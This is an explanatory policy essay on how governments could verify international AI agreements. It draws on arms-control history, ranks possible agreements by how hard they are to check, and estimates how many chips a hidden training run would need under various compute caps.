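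The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, much of it inside institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

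Inspections might not have been enough to prevent this. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and it may stand in a factory full of trade secrets, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Later talks on adding inspections failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets and export controls. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that when the military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, states need either better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to enforce limits on it.

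AI falls between the two cases, and which one it resembles depends on the limit:

- Limits on chips or large data centres are most like the missile treaties, because inspectors can count chips and satellites can see the largest sites. The comparison is imperfect because a silo has only one purpose and a data centre has many.
- A cap on training is more like a limit on warheads. Somebody or something has to look inside, and what it sees may be secret.
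- Limits on research are most like the ban on biological weapons. A small team can work on a better algorithm with ordinary equipment in an ordinary office.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check limits on research. It suggests governments may also want to ban research that would undermine verification, such as methods for training one model across many sites. But it does not settle which research a treaty should forbid, and governments would have to agree on that before inspectors could begin.

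Even when a country detects a violation, resolving it can take years. American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but Moscow did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke a treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington tends to keep honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The six-year dispute over the radar did not decide the Cold War, but a delay that long could matter much more in AI because the technology changes so quickly.

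### Agreements ranked by how much checking they need

The table lists the agreements from easiest to hardest to check. The verdicts on sharing research, joint projects and training caps follow Harack and colleagues, and the others are based on the methods described above.

| Agreement | What each side would have to check | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about AI incidents | Very little, since a warning is useful even if the other side sometimes stays silent | Yes |
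| Share safety research | Whether the methods work, which the recipient can test | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse |
| Run a joint project | Whether partners contribute what they promised and use it for the agreed purpose | Yes |
| Test models before public release | Whether the released model is the one that passed | Partly |
| Limit chips or the size of data centres | Existing chips, new chips and hidden sites | Partly, since small sites are hard to find |
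| Cap training runs | All of the above, plus what the chips compute | No, but probably within five years of serious effort |

A promise to report incidents is easy to make because it does not require the other side to monitor anything. A shared system that detected emergencies inside each country's computers would be much more demanding. Harack and colleagues say states could not verify such a system today and might not be able to in five years.

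Some agreements would be harder to check than a cap on training. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. To verify this, inspectors would need to know what the model was doing inside the company. Evaluators embedded in American companies might be able to see this, but China would have to trust their reports or send its own inspectors. Rules on military AI are harder still to verify, and Harack and colleagues expect states to have only a limited ability to check rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work.

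Neither of the 2026 agreements required either government to admit inspectors. The incident channel needs hardly any checking, while the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions would be almost impossible to check.

### If dangerous AI needs fewer chips

A stricter cap on training is harder to verify because it takes fewer chips to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten list the caps in four proposals. The MIRI treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban those above 10²⁵, and the other two set the limit at 10²⁷.

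Suppose an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its maximum. It would then perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Dividing each cap by that figure gives the number of chips needed to reach that cap in 100 days.

| Cap | H100s that reach it in 100 days | Could a government hide them? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 290 | Easily, since the site would look like an ordinary commercial building |
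| 10²⁵ | About 2,900 | Probably, since satellites do not reliably find sites this small |
| 10²⁷ | About 290,000 | Only with great difficulty if they were in one place |

MIRI's cap therefore depends almost entirely on tracking chips. A cap of 10²⁷ would be much easier to check but would still permit training runs 1,000 times as large as MIRI's allows.

Better algorithms make limits on training harder to verify every year. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues estimate, a training run that needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days today would need about 9,600 after one year, 3,200 after two and 360 after four. Satellites would probably detect a data centre with 29,000 H100s but not one with 360. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but then they would have to check smaller and smaller sites.

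Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. Ansari lists four ways: further training of an existing model, distillation, adding to a model after its initial training, and letting it compute for longer before it answers. Start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than frontier models, but the technique could eventually remove the need to gather the chips in one place.

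Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to be the first verification method to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Registries and inspections should remain effective for longer because they monitor each known chip, however few a violation requires. This is a reason to start a registry early, since any chips sold before it exists will have to be found later.

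Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could keep a given AI capability out of reach forever. They think verification should help governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This approach would suit a plan like Amodei's, which aims to gain a year or two for safety research. It is much less useful for a treaty that has to prevent superintelligence for decades, because the checks would need to improve at least as fast as the algorithms.
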